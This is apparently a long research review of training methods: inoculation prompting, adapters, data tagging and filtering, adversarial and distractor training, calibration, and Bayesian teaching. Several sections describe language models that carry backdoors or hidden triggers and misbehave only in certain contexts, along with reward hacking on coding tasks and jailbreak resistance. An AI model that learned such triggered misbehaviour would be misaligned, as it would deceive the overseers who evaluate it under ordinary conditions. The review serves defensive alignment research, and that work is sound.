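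Instructions that fail to bring out a behaviour before training usually protect poorly against it. In the sycophancy experiment, none of the instructions that left sycophancy at its original level worked. But some instructions protected Qwen-2-7B well against cheating on programming problems, even though none had made it cheat before training. Checking whether an instruction brings out the behaviour is therefore better for ruling out hopeless instructions than for finding the best one.

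Small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Tan and colleagues found a more surprising effect of wording when they applied the method to subliminal learning. Training on number sequences from a model told to love owls raised the share of answers naming the owl as favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. An instruction to love owls prevented the increase, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. They suspect that the numbers pass on a stronger association with the word "owl" rather than a liking for owls.

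### What the model still learns

An inoculated model may still learn the bad behaviour but show it only in certain contexts, which is uncomfortably similar to a backdoor. Tan and colleagues tested a model trained on insecure code written for teaching purposes. When they told it that they were teaching a class on cybersecurity, it gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The original model didn't do this under the same instruction.

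*Conditional misalignment* found that harmless instructions can act as triggers if they resemble the one from training, even if they have the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers and including reasoning in the training examples each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that instructions bring back more of the behaviour if they produce activations closer to those of the inoculation instruction. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording, so a developer who looks only for similar sentences may miss some triggers.

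Diluting bad examples with good ones has the same weakness. *Conditional misalignment* describes versions of GPT-4o trained on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the model was told to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code, it was still 22%. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the good examples had solved the problem.

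Inoculation can nevertheless protect against some deliberate backdoors. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a secret trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Adding an instruction that warned of malicious behaviour whenever "an unusual token" appeared made the trigger largely ineffective, even though the instruction didn't identify the token. To use this defence, a developer must still suspect a backdoor of this kind.

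Wichers and colleagues also report that, in early experiments, protection weakened with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually stopped taking the instruction at face value. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to behave badly on request. They also note that the method cannot protect against a flaw nobody has noticed, because someone has to describe the flaw in the instruction.

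### Inoculation adapters

An instruction can't bring out a behaviour that the model refuses to perform or can't perform. Riché and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the instruction with an adapter, the set of added weights that LoRA trains. They first train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted behaviour. Then they attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. The first adapter already supplies the bad behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Finally they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

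One of their tests used French written in a cipher. The first letter of each word moves 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8, the third 9 and so on, which turns the French word "chat" into "jpjd". They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. An instruction couldn't help because the model couldn't use the cipher on request. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its fine-tuning data contained no unencoded French.

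The adapters also left fewer hidden triggers. In three experiments, Riché and colleagues tested models with instructions that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or reused its keywords. These instructions brought back the unwanted behaviour in models trained with inoculation prompting, but the simplest kind of adapter added no triggers that the tests could detect. This makes sense, because the context in which the model learned to behave badly is removed with the adapter. An automated search for harmful behaviour didn't find new triggers either, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

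The protection depends on what the first adapter has learned. An adapter with random weights offered none, and one trained on an unrelated trait offered much less than one trained on the unwanted trait. The bad examples used to train the adapter didn't have to resemble the main training data, so a developer could reuse one collection of them for many tasks.

Across nine experiments, the simplest adapter suppressed unwanted behaviour strongly but also blocked more of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two more complicated versions, which learn when to weaken the first adapter, preserved more of the wanted behaviour but suppressed the unwanted behaviour less and left more triggers. The results are too uncertain to show how much better the adapters are overall. They are also less favourable to the HackerNoon essay than they may seem, because adding a collection of purely bad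 examples improves a model that has to learn from mixed data, but a developer with clean data wouldn't need it.

### Tags in the training text

Developers can also keep bad text and mark it as bad. In conditional pretraining, each piece of text carries a tag that describes its quality, much as a dated record carries its year, and the user or developer asks for the good kind when using the model. Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored text automatically and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten while largely preserving the model's abilities.

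Li and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of toxicity tag, a numerical score and a short sentence saying whether the post was toxic. On Toxigen, the models with tags scored 22.0 and 19.0, about half the clean model's 41.4. On Real Toxicity Prompts they scored 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly better than the clean model's 31.2. The tagged models' losses were 2.71 and 2.73. The model with 10% toxic data and weak steering did better on all three measures, but results from one small model can't settle which method is better in general.

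As Wichers and colleagues point out, tags require someone or something to sort good examples from bad ones. Inoculation prompting needs only a description of the bad behaviour, and the same description can go in front of every example. In their tests, adding it to entirely clean data didn't significantly harm performance on the main task, although it made one model worse at following instructions.

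O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined the two ideas. They invented a new token for a "quarantine" mode. Before any fine-tuning, they taught a model with 120 billion weights what the token meant, using about 300 million tokens of artificial documents about AI systems that behaved badly in this mode and normally outside it. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI suggests rest and ibuprofen. A researcher notes that outside the mode it would have told the user to contact the emergency services.

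The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with an instruction placing it in quarantine mode. When they tested it without the token, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the special documents. Misalignment on broader tests was 17%, compared with 41%. The same instruction had no benefit in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

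Ordinary inoculation prompting still worked better overall, and the results did not reliably carry over to related models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Instructions similar to those used in the fine-tuning also brought back some of the bad behaviour without the token, so the surrounding words could evidently become triggers too. The researchers had hoped that using a new word with no other meaning would make the behaviour harder to trigger by accident.

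### Leaving the text out

The strongest case against including bad text comes from dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering text related to biological weapons out of their training data. The models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the context, so filtering doesn't protect a model that can search the web.

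This is compatible with the findings on toxicity. A model has to recognise insults to avoid writing them, and users' messages will contain insults whatever developers remove from the training data. But a model can refuse to help with a biological weapon without knowing how to build one. Filtering is therefore more attractive when the information itself is dangerous, and including bad examples is more attractive when the model needs to recognise what it shouldn't do.

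Even text that describes bad behaviour can do harm. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a model's pretraining text discussed AI systems that behave well or badly. The model behaved worse when they added documents about misbehaving AI, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

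The quarantine documents also described misbehaving AI, yet they reduced misalignment. They differed in describing the behaviour as part of a special mode. The researchers also measured their effect on a model that was then fine-tuned on harmful advice. A developer whose fine-tuning data contains no harmful advice would have less to gain from such documents and might do better with descriptions of well-behaved AI.

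The choice also depends on who controls the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the steering on. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch the steering off, leaving the version that scored 49.5 for toxicity instead of 41.4. DPO is harder to undo because it changes the weights, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that such training bypasses a model's toxic mechanisms without removing them. They attacked the model with prompts, not further training, so toxic pretraining may make a model easier to correct but also easier to corrupt again.

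## Does practice with misleading evidence teach a model to question what it is told?

Models become harder to mislead when they practise on misleading inputs with the correct answer as the training target. Part of the improvement is a real ability to tell good information from bad, but the same models often make less use of correct information too. Training never rewards the mistake, so the main danger is that the model learns to distrust its input too much.

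### Training against an attacker

The oldest form of this idea is adversarial training. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, after finding that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it. The developer attacks the model, adds the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, trains again and repeats. In symbols, the aim is to

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

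Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, and S for the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The part in brackets finds the most harmful permitted change to each input, and training adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage. The label y stays the same because a picture of a panda still shows a panda after a few pixels are altered.

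Bishop's random noise protects a model against typical disturbances, while adversarial training protects it against the worst one. In the earlier example of a model that reads two thermometers, an attacker might shift each reading by up to 0.1 degrees. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, this causes an error of at most 0.1 degrees. If they are 50 and −49, the attacker can cause an error of 0.1 × (50 + 49) = 9.9 degrees by raising one reading and lowering the other.

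This protection usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the model has to stop relying on clues that are useful but easy to fake. Suppose a spam filter can judge messages by their wording, which is right for 98% of ordinary mail, or by the sender's address, which is right for 90%. If spammers can change the wording but not the address, adversarial training will teach the filter to rely on the address. The filter then withstands the attack, but it misjudges 10% of ordinary messages instead of 2%.

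Adversarial training also covers only the changes in S, and a real attacker may try others. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 report from the non-profit FAR.AI, tested this on language models with up to about a billion weights. The models classified texts such as film reviews and emails, and the attacker could add ten tokens to the end of each. Spam with ten odd tokens at the end is still spam, so the labels stayed correct. The researchers began with 2,000 clean examples and added 200 attacked ones in each round.

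Without this training, larger models were only slightly harder to fool, and not consistently. After ten rounds of training on film reviews, an attack using the same method but three times as many search steps fooled the smaller models about half the time and the larger ones less than 20% of the time. Training on randomly chosen tokens also gave some protection against tokens chosen by a search, but only in the larger models. The researchers suggest that the larger models had learned something like "if the last ten tokens look fishy, ignore them". This rule wouldn't help against a spammer who rewrites the whole message, a case they left for future work.

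### Reading unreliable documents

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The retrieved passages become part of the model's input, and some may be irrelevant or false. Developers can prepare a model for this by training it on a mix of useful, irrelevant and false passages while keeping the correct answer as the target.

| Passage supplied with "Who develops macOS?" | Target | What the model practises |
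|---|---|---|
| A history of Apple's software | Apple | Using the passage |
| An article about volcanoes | Apple | Ignoring the passage |
| An article that credits the BBC with macOS | Apple | Overriding the passage |

The mix of useful and misleading passages in the training data matters, because if every passage were irrelevant or false, the model could reach the lowest loss by ignoring them all.

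In 2024, Yoran and colleagues trained models to answer correctly despite noisy passages. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach fails to separate the skill of holding back when the passages contain nothing useful from the skill of picking out the useful part when they do. A model that learns only to hold back may ignore good evidence. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained a model on the two skills in separate stages, and it averaged 66 points across seven question-answering tests, compared with 60 for a standard retrieval system.

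### How much distractors lower accuracy

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured how badly distracting text affects reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They took 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests covering document search, reasoning, tool use, and alignment, which here includes social bias. They posed each question in four ways: alone, after random documents, after random chat conversations, and after a "hard negative", a text that seems relevant to the question but doesn't help to answer it. They filtered out distractors that changed or gave away the correct answer.

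| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the last row and somewhat exaggerates the problem. The scores are harmonic means, which a single very low result can pull down sharply, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 results fell from 48 to 27, or by 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that average fell from 80 to 57, or by 29%, which is still a large loss from text that should have made no difference. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but size alone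 is unlikely to solve the problem, since robustness within one family of models barely improved between 14 and 32 billion weights.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they became. When Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length, the longer answers were less accurate whenever a hard negative was present. Tools such as a search engine and a calculator improved the models' results when there were no distractors but worsened them when there were. The models apparently used the extra steps to build on the irrelevant text.

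### Learning to ignore distractors

For training, Lee and colleagues built a dataset called NoisyInstruct from an existing collection of questions and answers. They generated hints, which give useful background without revealing the answer, and distractors of the same three types as in the test. The model sees a question alone, with a hint, with a distractor, or with both, and the correct answer is the same in every case. Because distractors sometimes appear alongside useful hints, the model can't just ignore everything except the question.

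They used this dataset in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answer together with the useful reference text. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward when another model judged its final answer correct. The third method added a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful text in a marked part of its reasoning. They also tried prompting, which gives the model better instructions without training it. The table shows the scores with hard negatives.

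| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for answer and evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, even though every target was correct. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases existing abilities. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and seems to preserve more of what the model could already do.

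The reward for evidence helps because a correct answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. A model that remembers who develops macOS earns the same reward whether it read the useful passage, was confused by the distractor or guessed. With the additional reward, the model also earns credit for finding the useful passage, and the share of reasoning that followed distractors fell during training.

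The researchers also tried three methods of context engineering, in which language models rewrite the instructions or keep notes on what has worked. None helped noticeably. The methods removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed, and the models that carry them out are also vulnerable to distractors.

It is less clear whether the distractors in the training data caused the improvement, because Lee and colleagues didn't train a model with the same rewards and questions but no distractors. Their trained models also improved on tests without distractors, so some of the gain may come from more reinforcement learning. The method also relies on an outside check, since rewarding evidence requires knowing which text is useful. Most of the distractors were irrelevant rather than false, so the models got more practice judging relevance than truth.

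### False hints about idioms

A study of translation comes closer to testing whether a model can reject a false claim, and it includes the missing control. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences containing idioms, along with hints about the idioms' meanings. For example, the Finnish phrase "kankkulan kaivoon" means "down the drain". A correct hint gives that meaning, a literal one gives "to Kankkula's well", and an opposite one gives "to good use".

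They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same number of correct translations. The first version's examples had no hints. For the second, a third of the examples had an opposite hint, a third had a correct hint and a third had no hint. For the third, two thirds had an opposite hint and the rest had none. Another language model then rated how well each translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 to 3. These are the results for French into English.

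| Training | No hint | Correct hint | Opposite hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Without hints | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Correct and opposite hints | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Opposite hints only | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Compared with the same amount of training without hints, practice with opposite hints raised the score under a false hint from 1.1 to 1.8 but lowered the score with a correct hint from 2.4 to 2.2. The drop with correct hints was larger in languages where the model knew fewer idioms and needed the hints more, such as Japanese (2.4 to 1.9) and Hindi (2.2 to 1.7).

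Sun and colleagues also found that written reasoning could make a model more likely to follow misleading hints. Across ten language pairs, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.8 with opposite hints when it translated directly and 0.4 when it reasoned first. Sometimes it wrote in its reasoning that the hint contradicted the sentence, but still followed the hint in its translation.

### Recovering from flawed reasoning

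Developers can train a model to recover from bad reasoning by giving it some to continue. Amjith and colleagues did this with solutions to mathematics problems that began with a wrong step. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, applied the idea to safety.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. The reasoning supplied to the model might begin by assuming that the neighbour has agreed, so explaining does no harm. The model earns a low reward if it continues this reasoning and gives a harmful answer. To earn a high reward, it has to notice the bad assumption and return to a safe and helpful answer. During reinforcement learning, Peng and colleagues mixed such examples with ordinary prompts, where nobody had tampered with the model's reasoning.

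They report that the trained models were safer and better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The models also examined their own reasoning more often and kept their core reasoning ability. They refused fewer harmless requests than before, whereas a model that had simply become suspicious of everything would have refused more.

This method is probably the closest of these to the idea in the HackerNoon essay, because the model starts from a false assumption and learns to work its way out. It doesn't learn this through exploration alone, though, because it is rewarded for reaching acceptable conclusions, and somebody has to know in advance which those are.

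### Discernment or stubbornness

A test of discernment, as opposed to stubbornness, has to include true claims as well as false ones:

discernment = share of true claims adopted − share of false claims adopted

If a model's score is the percentage of true claims it accepts minus the percentage of false claims it accepts, a model that accepts everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, and one that accepts nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. The distinction between telling true claims from false ones and being more or less trusting overall also matters in research on how people respond to misinformation.

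Sun and colleagues measured how often the translations adopted each kind of hint, so this difference can be calculated. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct hints adopted, the share of opposite hints adopted, and the difference in percentage points.

| Training | French | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% − 68% = −1 | 75% − 64% = 11 | 85% − 74% = 11 |
| Without hints | 44% − 49% = −5 | 69% − 62% = 7 | 81% − 65% = 16 |
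| Correct and opposite hints | 32% − 21% = 11 | 51% − 23% = 28 | 70% − 42% = 28 |
| Opposite hints only | 30% − 11% = 19 | 48% − 16% = 32 | 54% − 26% = 28 |

Before training, the model adopted correct and opposite hints about French idioms equally often. After training with opposite hints, it adopted both kinds less often, but the drop was much larger for opposite hints. The model therefore learned more than a general resistance to hints. This is surprising for the version that never saw a correct hint in training, since it could have minimised its loss by ignoring all hints. Perhaps it learned to check hints against the sentence and its own knowledge, a check that correct hints pass more often.

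The figures for correct hints probably understate how well the models used them. A hint counts as adopted only if the model would have missed the meaning without it, so a model that already knows an idiom gets no credit for accepting a correct hint about it. The grading is also imperfect. The language model that graded the responses agreed with human judgements in 82% of the cases checked.

Stubbornness is a more obvious problem in conversation. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) tested models on dialogues with a partner who disagreed with them. In half the dialogues, the model began with a right answer and its partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model began with a wrong answer and its partner argued for the right one. A model that never gives way ends up right only in the first half, and one that always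 gives way ends up right only in the second.

Models trained only to resist false arguments got better at resisting them but lost the ability to accept true corrections. Training only on accepting corrections generally had the reverse effect. A model trained on a balance of both can't succeed by always holding firm or always giving in, so it has to use the content of the argument or its own knowledge to decide. This balanced training consistently gave the best overall accuracy. Training data from models with 7 and 8 billion weights even improved a model with 70 billion.

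They also had a strong model discuss questions with a weaker one. Without balanced training, the team's accuracy depended on which model spoke first. Training only to resist or only to accept didn't fix this and made the team less accurate. With balanced training, the team did well whichever model spoke first. But balanced training requires knowing which side is right in each dialogue.

### Expressing doubt as confidence

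A model that can't tell which passage is right can at least lower its confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested whether models do this, using the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer but gets only half of them right has a calibration error of 0.4. All four open models tested had an average error above 0.4 on four sets of questions with passages from a standard search system.

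They then added misleading passages to a correct one. False passages made the answers much less reliable, but the models stayed about as confident as with the correct passage alone. Kim and colleagues had also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence held steady, but that was easier to justify because its accuracy hadn't fallen. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident, as if more text meant more evidence.

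Liu and colleagues had each model answer each question several times using mixed passages. Each time, the model first had to judge whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed. From the attempts with correct judgements, the researchers chose those whose confidence best matched the result, high for a right answer and low for a wrong one. Training on about 2,000 of these examples was enough to reduce the average calibration error across the four models from 0.41 to 0.30.

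Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning left the average calibration error at 0.41. The written judgements about the passages therefore seem to matter, which suggests that the models learned more than to state lower numbers. But an error of 0.30 is still poor, since Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the level above which calibration is unsatisfactory. The method is also meant mainly to make stated confidence more accurate rather than to improve answers, so a misled model may still be wrong but should sound less sure.

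### When the document is right

One rule behind this training is that a model should rely on its own memory when some passages make false claims that conflict with the rest, because it can't reliably tell which passage is true. This works well for stable facts but is wrong when the model's memory is out of date and the document is correct.

Suppose the model's memory is right with probability m and a document with probability d, independently of each other. If they disagree and one of them is right, the probability that it is the document is

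P(document is right) = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

Suppose documents are right 80% of the time. For capital cities, the model's memory might be right 95% of the time, so when only one of the two is right, it is the document just 17% of the time. For the current holders of public offices, memory might be right 40% of the time, and that figure rises to 86%. Under these assumptions, the best rule is to trust whichever source is more reliable for that kind of question, so neither "trust the document" nor "trust your memory" works for every kind.

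Training data can teach a model the wrong balance between trusting a document and trusting its own memory. If the document is false in every disagreement in the training set, d is zero there, and the model has no reason to learn that documents sometimes correct it. In use, the document may be right much more often. For example, when Hossain and colleagues' models favoured the former holder of an office, a news article could often have corrected them.

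*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can keep to its remembered answer when a passage contradicts it. When asked who develops macOS, a model still answered Apple after reading a passage that named the BBC. The paper notes that the same resistance occurs when the passage is correct and the model's memory is outdated. A developer who tests only with false passages would count the resistance as a success and miss the cases where it produces outdated answers.

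A model can't tell from the disagreement alone which source is right, just as no one could tell from the pothole reports how many potholes had gone unreported. It needs more information, such as a document's date, its source's track record or a second document with independent evidence for the same conclusion. Some researchers train models directly to weigh such evidence by the rules of probability, an approach called Bayesian teaching.

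Another option is to find better documents. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that contain a false belief, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" An ordinary search may return documents that support the belief because they use the same words. The researchers wrote several versions of each training question, adding false beliefs and distractions, then scored each document by the share of versions that a language model answered correctly after reading it. They trained a smaller model to predict these scores. When no document scores high enough, the system declines to answer. This method leaves the language model unchanged, but producing the training scores still requires questions with known answers.

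### Errors that were not in the training

Training a model on one kind of false hint only partly helps it handle others. Sun and colleagues trained with hints that gave the opposite of an idiom's meaning, then tested with literal translations. The French score was 1.8, compared with 1.5 after training without hints. The Japanese score was 1.4 with either training, and the Hindi score fell from 1.3 to 1.1. A literal translation is often a useful clue to an idiom's meaning, so a model with little other knowledge may do worse if it rejects the translation. The training didn't help with correct hints whose words were out of order, but those hints contained no false information for the model to resist.

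Better-calibrated confidence carried over more reliably. The models in *NOVA* had practised with three passages, but when given five, their average calibration error was still 8 percentage points lower than that of the untrained versions. With real Wikipedia passages from a different search method, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30. The Wikipedia result matters because a language model had written the misleading passages for training, and they might have had a recognisable style. However, all of these tests used short factual questions, and none of the models had more than 8 billion weights.

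Some of the other results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar errors than they seem. *Lost in the Noise* tested on new questions, but with the same three types of distractor as in training. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* used a different language model to write the misleading test questions, but with the same three kinds of flaw as in training. Peng and colleagues tried a harder test, in which attackers adapted to the trained model and repeatedly tried to override its reasoning, and they report that it stayed safe.

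## Can a model learn to revise its beliefs from a teacher that is often wrong?

Language models that copied a teacher that was wrong about 40% of the time learned to revise their guesses better than models that copied only correct answers. The teacher's mistakes were the best guesses the evidence allowed at the time. When researchers replaced these with random mistakes at the same rate, most of the benefit disappeared.

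### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 50% chance that a bridge is closed, and then someone reports that it is. With X for "the bridge is closed" and E for the report, the new probability is

P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X)]

Here P(E | X) is the chance of such a report if the bridge is closed, and P(E | not X) is the chance of one if it is open. For a source that is right 90% of the time in either case, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the driver should now be 90% sure. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the driver should be 60% sure.

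| Belief before the report | Source right 90% of the time | Source right 60% of the time | Source right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 14% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% | 80% |

Each report multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r), where r is how often the source is right. This factor is 9 for the 90% source, the best in the table, and 1.5 for the 60% source. Six independent reports from 60% sources multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, slightly more than one report from the 90% source. But if all six sources read the same mistaken post, their reports count as only one. A learner that treats coherent errors as independent will become far too confident.

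### Guessing which flight someone wants

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a task for which they could calculate exactly how beliefs should change. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user over five rounds. In each round it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then reveals which flight they wanted but never states any preferences, so the model has to infer them from these choices.

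For each of the four features, a user has one of five preferences, from strongly wanting low values to strongly wanting high ones. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 users after leaving out the one who is indifferent to all four features. Some users want long, expensive flights, so a model can't succeed by assuming that everyone prefers cheap ones. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

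Without further training, most models barely learned from the users' choices. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after the first round and still 37% after the fifth. Thirty rounds didn't help, and neither did asking it to reason step by step. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time of the tests, reached 51%. People who played the assistant did improve over the rounds.

### A perfect teacher and an informed one

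Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on conversations between the users and one of two teachers. The oracle is given each user's preferences and always recommends the right flight. The Bayesian assistant is given only the user's choices so far. It starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, rules out those that conflict with the user's choices, and recommends the flight that scores best on the average of the remaining sets. It is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, which the researchers treat as the best any system could do with so little evidence.

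| Correct after five rounds | No fine-tuning | Taught by the oracle | Taught by the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

All three models did better after copying the teacher that makes mistakes than after training on correct answers. The mistakes were in the training targets, where errors usually do the most harm. The users and the number of conversations were the same for both teachers, so neither explains the difference.

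A control experiment shows that the kind of mistake matters. The Bayesian assistant is wrong about 40% of the time over the five rounds, so Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with a randomly chosen wrong flight. Gemma reached only 45% with these errors, compared with 61% when all the oracle's answers were correct. With three options and unlimited data, a learner could in theory tolerate random errors in up to two thirds of its targets, but 6,240 conversations were apparently too few.

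### Why informed mistakes can teach more

Suppose a user's first choice was both the cheapest flight and the earliest. Among users who would choose this way, perhaps 70% care more about price and 30% about leaving early. The next round offers a cheaper flight and an earlier one. The Bayesian assistant recommends the cheaper flight to all of these users and is wrong for 30% of them. The oracle recommends the cheaper flight to 70% and the earlier one to 30%.

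The conversations up to that point are identical, so a model that copies the oracle can't work out why the answers differ. They depend on knowledge the model doesn't have, whereas the Bayesian assistant's best guesses follow from evidence it can see. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that they expected these guesses to teach a model to stay uncertain and update its beliefs.

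This explanation is probably incomplete. With unlimited data, a model that copied the oracle would learn to give the cheaper flight a probability of 0.7. It would then recommend that flight every time, as the Bayesian assistant does. Training on the assistant's guesses should therefore only teach the same thing faster, yet Qiu and colleagues report that training on more conversations brought no significant improvement.

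Practice with corrections may also help. The oracle is never wrong, so a model trained to copy it gets no examples of a user correcting the assistant, although users often correct the model when it makes its own recommendations. Random mistakes would provide the same practice, but the harm from the bad targets may have hidden any benefit.

The Bayesian assistant also needs a lot of information about the task, including which features matter and how users weigh them. Its calculation assumes that users always choose the flight that suits them best. Its starting assumptions about how common each preference is can be wrong, though. When the researchers made them the opposite of Gemma's, the model that copied the assistant still reached 66%. For the self-reported diagnoses, a similar teacher would need information about how often people with each illness report each set of symptoms, and the reports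 alone can't supply that.

### Hotels, shopping and inconsistent users

The models that had trained on flights also became better at recommending hotels and products from a shopping site.

| Correct after five rounds | No fine-tuning | Taught by the oracle | Taught by the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
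| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Shopping is the harder test, because real products come with long written descriptions and the researchers couldn't easily list every possible preference. Models trained directly on shopping reached 81% to 84%, so the skill only partly carried over. For Qwen, the Bayesian assistant's advantage over the oracle shrank to three points.

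The simulated users always chose the flight that suited them best, but real people don't, so the researchers made the simulated users sometimes choose a different one. When this happened in 10% to 60% of choices, the Gemma model that had copied the Bayesian assistant did better than the assistant itself. This is probably because the assistant rules out any preferences that conflict with a choice, so a single mistaken choice can permanently eliminate the true preferences. The model had learned only an approximation of that rule, which was less affected by mistaken choices.

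The researchers also recruited 500 people to choose flights, and their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. Models taught by the Bayesian assistant improved over the rounds and did better than those taught by the oracle, but they didn't all beat the original models. Most people want cheap flights, so the original models did well by guessing that users would choose them, though they learned nothing about individual users.

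### What changes inside the model

A model could make better recommendations without keeping track of what the user might want. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such tracking in the internal activity of Qiu and colleagues' models. Two of the five researchers had worked on the original experiment, so the check is not fully independent.

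The Gemma model taught by the Bayesian assistant made the same recommendation as the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model taught by the oracle. Simple classifiers could also extract estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, and the estimates from the Bayesian-taught model were closer to the correct ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models used these estimates by altering their internal activity to represent a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. A model that uses its estimates should change its recommendation when the new preference favors a different option and keep it otherwise. The model taught by the Bayesian assistant did this with 77% accuracy, compared with 52% for the one taught by the oracle, which is close to chance.

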